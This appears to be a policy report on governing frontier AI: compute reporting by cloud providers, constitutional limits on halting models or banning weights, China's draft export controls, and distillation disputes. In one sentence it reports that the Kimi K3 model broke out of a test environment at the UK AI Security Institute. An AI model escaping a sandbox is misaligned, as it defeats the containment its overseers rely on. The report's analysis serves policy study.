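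Customers could also split their work among providers to stay below a threshold, much as money launderers break up large deposits. For example, a developer that needs 40,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, could rent them from three providers in turn for 30 days each. Each provider would see only about 4 × 10^25 operations, but it would also see the customer using 40,000 chips at once, a rate that would exceed 10^26 in about 72 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total.

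A developer that rented chips from several providers at once would be harder to catch, and providers would have to share information to find it. The November rule partly addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which operate as a single pool even if they are far apart. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it would work well for serving customers or running many small experiments.

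Strict checks in one country may also drive customers to clouds elsewhere. For now, leading American developers could not easily leave, because of where the compute is and the contracts they have signed for it. Smaller and foreign developers have more choice. Washington's response is to apply its controls to chips abroad, and the Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

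Heim and colleagues discuss a version with more incentives, in which countries that adopt common checks get access to advanced chips. They concede that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in chips. Huawei gives Chinese companies an alternative that none of these checks can reach, and it will become more attractive as Huawei's chips improve.

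### Providers that compete with their customers

The cloud providers best placed to check developers also compete with many of them. If the law required Google to verify Anthropic's training runs, Google would have a reason to ask for more detail than it needed, and could learn when Anthropic's next model was due. It could also be too quick to find a violation.

A provider that owns part of its customer has the opposite incentive. Amazon makes money when Anthropic's models succeed, so it may not search thoroughly for an unreported training run. Heim and colleagues worry more about such collusion than about sabotage. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and perhaps licences for providers, along with antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. Structural separation would remove both incentives, but with the drawbacks described earlier.

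Careful rules could limit the harm to rival AI developers without breaking up the cloud providers. A provider could send a fixed set of figures directly to the regulator and keep them from its own model laboratory. It would cut off a customer only when the government ordered it to, and the customer could appeal. A non-discrimination duty would stop it from using compliance as an excuse to serve a rival last. The provider could still draw conclusions about its customers from their bills, as it can now.

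Anthropic's plan to lease its own data centres would prevent its rivals from seeing some of its work. It would also leave the large cloud providers with less to report, so a government that relied on them would have to extend the reporting duty to whoever runs the new sites.

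## What constitutions and courts allow

Anthropic obeyed the June order and Legion LegalTech dropped its suit, so no judge has decided whether the US government may halt a frontier model. Courts haven't tested most of the other powers either. A court would have to decide whether the government was restricting speech, whether Congress had authorised it to act, and whether it owed anyone compensation. Judges have answered these questions in cases about encryption software, steel mills and telephone networks, and lawyers on both sides now rely on those cases.

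### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. In the late 1990s, when the government still restricted strong encryption much as it restricted weapons, appeals courts began to consider whether the amendment covers computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to export it. In 1996 President Clinton moved this licensing to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting code online as an export if foreigners could reach it. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

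In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher, writing for two of the three appeals judges, ruled for Bernstein. She found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the government could not make them wait for a licence that officials might refuse for any reason. She called the holding narrow, accepted that much software is not expressive, and took no view on object code. The dissenting judge thought that nearly everyone who exports encryption code wants to use it and few want to discuss it.

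Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

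*Junger* still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, though only on source code. The *Bernstein* opinion binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case but never reheard it. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the government settled. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) seems more accurate in reporting that regulators loosened the rules before the planned rehearing and that the case ended years later on a technicality.

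The most recent appellate ruling protects code less. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that a particular use of the code is expressive. A court then considers the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed, the company that published the files, had described them too vaguely to pass this test. Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, reported that the court refused a rehearing in April. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court,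 arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

Most of the Third Circuit's factors count against treating model weights as speech. Rozenshtein argues mainly that even a skilled engineer cannot read them. They are billions of numbers that determine how a machine responds to an input, so they resemble object code more than source code. He accepts that people can learn from weights by running them, but selling a padlock is not speech even though people can learn from taking one apart.

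Paradis (2024) replies in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that weights are data representing the speech on which the developer trained the model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would express a different outlook from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech, even with algorithms. He also compares weights to a digital photograph, which is unreadable until software decodes it.

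The photograph is a weak comparison, because decoding it produces an image the photographer chose, while running a model produces answers nobody has written. *Moody* gives him better support, but Justice Barrett suggested there that a company might not be exercising editorial judgement if it left the decisions to AI. Rozenshtein seems right about a file that people download mainly to run. A laboratory that published weights for other researchers to study would have a better claim under the Third Circuit's test, if it explained that use in its complaint.

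Even if weights are not speech, a ban on them could interfere with other people's rights. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not speech, and that people may have a similar right to use a model. He answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights, but that answer would not help a government that had also halted the hosted model.

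Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. This is easier to argue for answers than for weights, because answers are ordinary language that people read. The question is still unsettled, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

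### Scrutiny and prior restraint

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that First Amendment protection for models would not rule out regulation. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a rule does not target the content of speech. The government must then show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the restriction must not go much further than that interest requires.

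The government often wins under the intermediate standard. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did on a computer. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and gave considerable weight to Congress's view of the security risk.

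A legislature's choice of threshold could affect which standard courts apply. A limit of 10^26 FLOP doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, so it is easier to defend as neutral, but it would cover harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A limit based on whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen fits the danger better but looks more like a rule about content. A limit based on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is easier to defend on this point, since breaking into a computer is conduct.

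A ban on publishing weights would also be a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government gave up the case within months because similar information had appeared elsewhere. An injunction against one laboratory's weights could likewise become pointless if similar weights appeared elsewhere.

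The government can sometimes require a licence before publication if the procedure is fair enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short fixed time limit, quick court review, and a censor who goes to court and carries the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants First Amendment protections in any licensing regime regardless. That is sensible, because a legislature that omits them risks losing the whole scheme. A scheme that followed *Freedman* might work like this:

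1. A statute or published rule states which test results can lead to refusal.
2. The agency decides by a fixed date, such as 30 days after it receives the model.
3. If it wants to refuse, it goes to court and proves that publication would be dangerous.
4. A judge rules by a second fixed date, and the developer keeps the weights private until then.

Under *Freedman*, a developer could normally publish if the agency missed its deadline, so an agency with too few testers could allow an irreversible release by doing nothing. Congress could pay for more testers or allow one short extension, but an open-ended delay would repeat the flaw that Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. The government might more easily defend a threshold based only on compute, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that permit rules unrelated to content need clear standards and court review but not all of *Freedman*'s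 procedure.

The June order met none of these conditions. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called it a prior restraint or licensing system because Anthropic needed official approval to operate an expressive service. Washington's secret benchmark for frontier models would also be hard to defend if the government ever made its review compulsory.

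Powers over compute are less open to free-speech challenges than powers over the release of model weights. Judge Fletcher discussed a Supreme Court example of a building-permit law that happens to apply to a newspaper's new printing plant. Such a law is too general to raise a censorship claim unless officials misuse it. A rule that singled out AI developers would be more open to challenge, since the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. The government would reply that it was limiting dangerous capabilities, and that a data centre has many uses besides producing speech.

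The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their regulatory powers to punish or suppress opinions they dislike. This limit applies whether or not model weights are speech. A developer would still have to prove that officials had this motive, which is difficult when the government keeps its reasons secret.

Reporting duties can also raise free-speech issues, because they compel a company to speak. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. But he reviewed it more strictly than courts usually review disclosure rules, and he thought xAI might win. The case is on appeal, and its result could affect public reporting of risks or research compute.

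### Whether Congress granted the power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied mainly on his powers as president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Jackson's separate opinion. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered granting a power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

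Courts would be most likely to uphold an order that made a data centre put defence work first, provided it stayed within the Defense Production Act. They would be least likely to uphold an order seizing the data centre, because Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse. That power was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, although his lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions.

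No statute clearly lets the executive require approval before every frontier release. Rozenshtein, Kevin Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed why it lacks that authority on Scaling Laws, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The Remote Access Security Act would help the government, but the House's approval of the bill in January does not by itself give the executive any new power.

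Courts also defer less to agencies than they once did. Until 2024, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that rule, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give some weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently. Commerce would have trouble claiming such consistency in a dispute over hosted access, because for years it took the opposite position in its advisory opinions.

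However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue agencies and the basis for *Loper Bright*. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers, though the Supreme Court said in a 2025 case about nuclear waste that the latter argument rarely succeeds. A court might therefore dismiss an ordinary complaint that Commerce had misread the law, and never decide what "export" means. This makes the free-speech claims more important.

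The major-questions doctrine also limits agencies by requiring clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. Courts are especially suspicious when officials claim a new power under an old statute. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2023 to stop President Biden from cancelling student loans, although the statute let officials "waive or modify" loan requirements. A nationwide cap on AI research under the 1950 Defense Production Act would be an obvious target for such a challenge. Halting one company's model for 18 days is a smaller step, but it rests on the very broad claim that Commerce can require licences for all foreign use of hosted AI.

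### The emergency economic powers act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block many dealings with foreigners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the majority noted that the government could not name any statute where a power to regulate included a power to tax.

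The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented with two others, would not extend the doctrine to foreign-affairs statutes. A company that used the doctrine to challenge an export order could not count on five votes. Its chances would be better against a domestic measure, such as a cap on research compute, though the government would probably describe that as a national security measure too.

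The government used to rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld a presidential order suspending legal claims against Iran even though the Act's text did not authorise it. The Court has now called that decision exceedingly narrow, so the government would find it harder to argue that several related statutes together imply a power over AI that none of them grants.

Even so, the tariff ruling would do little to protect AI companies from a ban. The Court called tariffs different in kind from the Act's other powers, and the Act expressly lets a president "prohibit" imports and exports. The ruling would be more useful if the government tried to use the Act to charge a fee on exported chips. The Constitution also forbids Congress from taxing exports.

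The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988, is a bigger obstacle to using the Act against models. It stops a president from using the Act to restrict trade in information or "informational materials", directly or indirectly, and Congress extended it in 1994 to cover any format. It does not protect some exports that other laws control. Legion relied on the Amendment, but Treasury rules deny the exemption to works that do not yet exist at the time of the transaction, and Claude writes each answer after the user asks for it. Published weights are a finished file, so they fit the exemption better if a court accepts that they are information.

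In 2019 Trump issued an executive order under the Act to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American networks. According to Harvard Law Review, the 2019 order is a poor basis for the order against Anthropic because it is aimed at imports. That aim would make it a better basis for a ban on downloading the Chinese open model Kimi K3, but the Berman Amendment would still apply. When Trump used the Act against TikTok in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have indirectly restricted the videos users shared.

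### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. An owner who wins a claim usually receives money but the order stays in force, so the Amendment makes some powers expensive to use.

The clearest takings are physical. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it made farmers set aside. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished businesses open to the public, which have less right to keep people out. A rule reserving part of a data centre for rivals would therefore be easier to defend against Amazon, which rents capacity to anyone who can pay, than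 against Meta, which does not run a cloud.

When the government only restricts how an owner uses property, courts decide whether the restriction is a taking by considering the financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the restriction. An 18-day halt would almost never qualify. Making a developer hand over its weights raises a more serious takings claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property. If the government promised to keep a model confidential during testing and then gave it to a competitor, it would probably have to compensate the developer.

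Whether a government can lawfully compel a company to give others access to its compute usually depends on the price the company is paid. A regulated company is entitled to a chance to recover its costs and earn a fair return, but not to the highest price it could get. In 2002 the US Supreme Court upheld rules that made telephone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices based on what an efficient new network would cost. A regulated price for chips could still be too low if the regulator assumed the chips stay useful for longer than they do.

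Customers who lose computing capacity under an allocation order may receive no compensation. In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate, including steel that the Omnia company had contracted to buy at a low price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing. In 1931, the Court awarded compensation to International Paper, which had lost its right to draw water at Niagara Falls when the government requisitioned the power there. A laboratory that leases specific machines would resemble International Paper, while one that has only bought a quantity of computing time would be much closer to Omnia.

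When a court orders a company to sell a business as a remedy for violating competition law, the government does not normally have to compensate the owner, who keeps the proceeds of the sale. Congress can also separate industries without proving that anyone broke the law. In 1906 it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1909. A 1935 law broke up sprawling electricity holding companies, and the Court upheld that in 1946.

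The 1935 law gave a company a year to comply with an order, and the regulator could extend that by another year. Senator Sanders's bill would allow 90 days, which would give owners a better argument that it forces them to sell their property for less than it is worth. His plan to put half of each company's shares in a public fund would be much harder to defend than a forced sale, unless a court accepted it as a tax.

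### Property and business freedom in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, and the freedom to conduct a business. It requires fair compensation when public authorities take property but allows laws that regulate its use in the general interest. A developer could also rely on the Charter's protection of expression and scientific research, so it might not have to prove that weights are speech in the American sense.

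European courts usually decide such cases with a proportionality test. A restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be able to achieve that aim. It fails the test if a less burdensome measure would work equally well, or if its burden is excessive compared with its benefit. For example, if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open model because the model could help with cyberattacks, the developer could argue that the order was useless because other copies existed, or that a delay would have protected the public equally well.

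In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule close to compelled access. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show certain football matches in Austria, but EU law let other broadcasters use short extracts for news. Those broadcasters had to pay only the direct cost of access, which in practice was nothing. The court accepted this because the extracts were short and the public had an interest in the news. A data centre's owner would have a stronger objection to reserving capacity without being paid a fair price, because it would lose rent from other customers.

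The EU's main competition regulation also requires a form of proportionality. The Commission can order a break-up only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more than the break-up. It would therefore have to explain why a non-discrimination duty could not solve the problem. China's constitution also mentions free speech and private property, but its courts cannot strike down laws for violating them.

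### How the American tests apply to four powers

| Power | Is it an unlawful limit on speech? | Has Congress granted it? | Must the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order halting a hosted model | **Unsettled.** No appeals court has decided whether a model's answers are speech. | **Unsettled.** The main dispute is whether foreign use of a hosted model is an export. | **Mostly settled.** A short halt is very unlikely to be a taking. |
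| Ban on publishing weights | **Unsettled.** If weights are speech, a licensing scheme needs clear standards and court review. | **Mostly settled.** No statute clearly authorises a general ban, so Congress would have to pass one. | **Unsettled.** The claim is weak if the developer can still sell hosted access. |
| Allocation order | **Mostly settled.** A general supply rule is lawful unless officials use it to punish opinions. | **Settled** for defence contracts while the Defense Production Act is in force. **Unsettled** for giving one laboratory most of the compute or capping research. | **Settled** for property the government seizes. **Unsettled** for customers who lose rented capacity. |
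| Structural separation | **Mostly settled.** Courts would probably treat it as ordinary economic regulation. | **Settled.** Congress can order it by statute, and courts can order it after a competition violation. | **Mostly settled** if owners have time to sell at a fair price. **Unsettled** for a rushed sale. |

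## Whether limits on open weights work when other countries publish

Even a law that survived every constitutional challenge would bind only the developers a country's courts can reach. If Congress banned the publication of powerful models, Meta would have to comply, but a programmer in Ohio could still download the latest model from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The ban would deprive Americans of the benefits of domestic open models while leaving criminals with most of the tools Congress wanted to keep from them.

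On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The next day Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. R Street's *Model Panic* puts that model's benchmark scores within one percentage point of those of the leading American models, at about a fifth of the price. R Street is a free-market think tank that defends open models, and a small difference in benchmark scores can hide a larger one in hard tasks such as hacking. Even so, people who lost Fable 5 had a capable substitute within a day that American officials could not switch off.

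An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would spread Chinese models around the world instead. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers should still have to reduce the foreseeable risks of their models, whether open or closed. The two positions are compatible until a developer wants to publish a model that has failed its safety tests. Whether blocking that release achieves anything depends on how soon a foreign developer will publish an equally dangerous model.

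### How far open models lag

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch usually combines many benchmarks into one score and counts the months between when a closed model first reaches a given score and when an open model first matches it. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel measure the gap in performance instead of time and put it at about 15%.

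These figures are useful but rough. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, so a model whose scores have caught up may still be worse at ordinary work. Laboratories also use their best models internally before launching them, so comparing launch dates understates their lead. An average over many skills is a poor guide to any single danger, because an open model could be a year behind in biology and only two months behind in programming.

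A lead of this length gives defenders some time. Suppose a laboratory has a closed model that can find a new class of software flaw. It gives defenders access one month before launch, and an open model matches it four months after launch. Defenders then have five months before attackers can run such a model unsupervised, or eight if the open model takes seven months to catch up. That may be long enough for a large software company to fix its products, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update remotely.

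A ban on American open weights would leave those five months unchanged as long as the best open models came from China. It would protect them only if an American laboratory was about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. The European think tank CFG notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their frontier systems closed, so this is unlikely at present. The ban would therefore mostly forbid what the leading companies already choose not to do, though it would matter a great deal if one of them decided to publish.

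### Who uses Chinese open models

According to the Manhattan Institute, developers who want a model they can download and modify now usually start with a Chinese one. The institute thinks price is the main reason. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of the computing. The institute also credits Chinese state subsidies.

Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models did. That count is over a year old, and the Chinese share may well have grown since. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a single download can serve a whole company.

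Governments depend on open weights too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, reports that 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 are trained from scratch, and four projects do both. This means 23 of the 40 would be affected if developers stopped releasing new open models. Those 23 may not all use Chinese models, but CFG warns that European governments that adopt Chinese models uncritically are exchanging one dependency for another.

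### China's draft export controls

Only the Chinese government could directly stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and it has taken a step towards gaining that power. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue rests on China's foreign trade law and its rules on technology trade, which are separate from its controls on dual-use goods.

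Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the draft, counts six that would be prohibited exports and 17 that would need a licence. The proposed prohibitions include malicious code that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category of information.

The licence requirement that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models. Core technology includes the weights, but also important intermediate versions, source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, a model falls under the requirement if it meets any one of three tests:

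- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

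The second test catches models that the first one misses, because Chinese developers often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. One of the two Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. If Alibaba trained the model on 35 trillion tokens, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would have needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

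A developer could avoid the second test by building a slightly smaller model. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion parameters and which Z.ai says performs like models with two to three trillion. The third test might still apply to such a model, but the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings often disagree, so a developer may find it hard to know in advance whether its model is in the top ten.

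Accounts of the draft differ on how these tests relate to the training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the restriction as covering models trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose release might endanger national security or the economy. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as a separate ground for control with its own exceptions. One exception covers models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, if the developer also meets several safety conditions. The law firm's reading is more convincing because it follows the draft item by item. The difference matters because, under Bloomberg's reading, a top-ten model trained without important data would escape the restriction.

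A covered model's treatment would depend on how it reaches foreigners. The table combines the Commerce Ministry's statements as reported by The Straits Times and Global Times.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or online service | No control |
| Leaves already published weights online | No control |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence once the developer registers |
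| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Supplies the model to a foreign company's cloud | Counts as an export and would apparently need an ordinary licence |

The Chinese draft does not cover hosted access, which Lutnick treated as an export in June. Like the American exclusion for published software, the draft does not restrict what is already public. Unlike the American exclusion, it would require a Chinese developer to register before publishing a covered model.

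*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, promises "immediate approval upon filing" for open-source work. If officials keep that promise, the draft will not stop any open releases, though officials will know about them in advance. The draft also creates a procedure that officials could later slow down or make conditional. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly concludes that Beijing is allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

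Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what automatic approval will mean in practice. He told the South China Morning Post that the new paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with global cloud providers, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). But a cloud provider could download any model that the developer had published, so the licence would matter mainly for closed models and for partners that want a model before its public release.

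One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even those already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It is unclear whether the duty covers publishing weights. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-sourcing. Akin describes the scope of the duty as unsettled.

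### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue.

The draft exempts anything already public, so ChinaTalk expected developers to have a reason to release large open models quickly, before it became law. Alibaba instead released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson also report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

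Some of this caution predates the draft. In July the Commerce Ministry discussed limits on foreign access, including a bar on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba also has commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, as it did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. The developers had safety reasons too. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

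If Chinese developers keep reducing their models' hacking skills, the gap on cyber tasks could grow while the general gap stays the same. The effect would last only if they left the skills out of the models, since users can retrain a model that has the skills but refuses to use them.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies have a different complaint, that Chinese developers distil their models. In February 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the architecture.

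Reuters independently reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The documents mostly describe smaller, cheaper systems, so they do not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

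If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's figure of 200 million exchanges would come to 400 billion tokens. Developers typically use tens of trillions to give a large model its basic abilities. Distilled answers are far more valuable per token than ordinary web pages, particularly for refining an existing model, but a company could not build a frontier model from them alone, and it would still need a great deal of compute.

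American and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The Entity List names foreign companies that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence.

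The next day, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. But Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the listings. By mid-October, the administration had still not listed any companies over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

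Commerce listed seven companies on 23 November, including Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. Alibaba denies that Apex ever did so. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. No sanction for distillation appears to have become public by early December.

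Adding a developer to the Entity List would not by itself prohibit people from downloading its published models. The list restricts what people supply to the listed company, and downloading its weights supplies it with nothing, so the government would need another law to forbid that. SiliconANGLE suggests a broader effect when it describes an earlier plan to list Chinese laboratories as one that would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

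The companies' own defences have probably had more effect. For example, Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule partly because of such safeguards, and Moonshot has switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. Moonshot's switch suggests that one company's defences mostly divert distillation to its competitors' models unless they adopt the same defences.

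### Where a limit can still take hold

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Three chokepoints worth testing are the moment before publication, the supply of chips, and the services through which most people use a model.

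Control before publication works best, but each government can exercise it only over its own developers. The EU claims somewhat wider authority, since its AI Act also applies to foreign developers that place models on the European market. A fine would matter to Alibaba, which sells to European customers, but a small foreign laboratory that only posts weights online and has no European office or revenue could ignore one.

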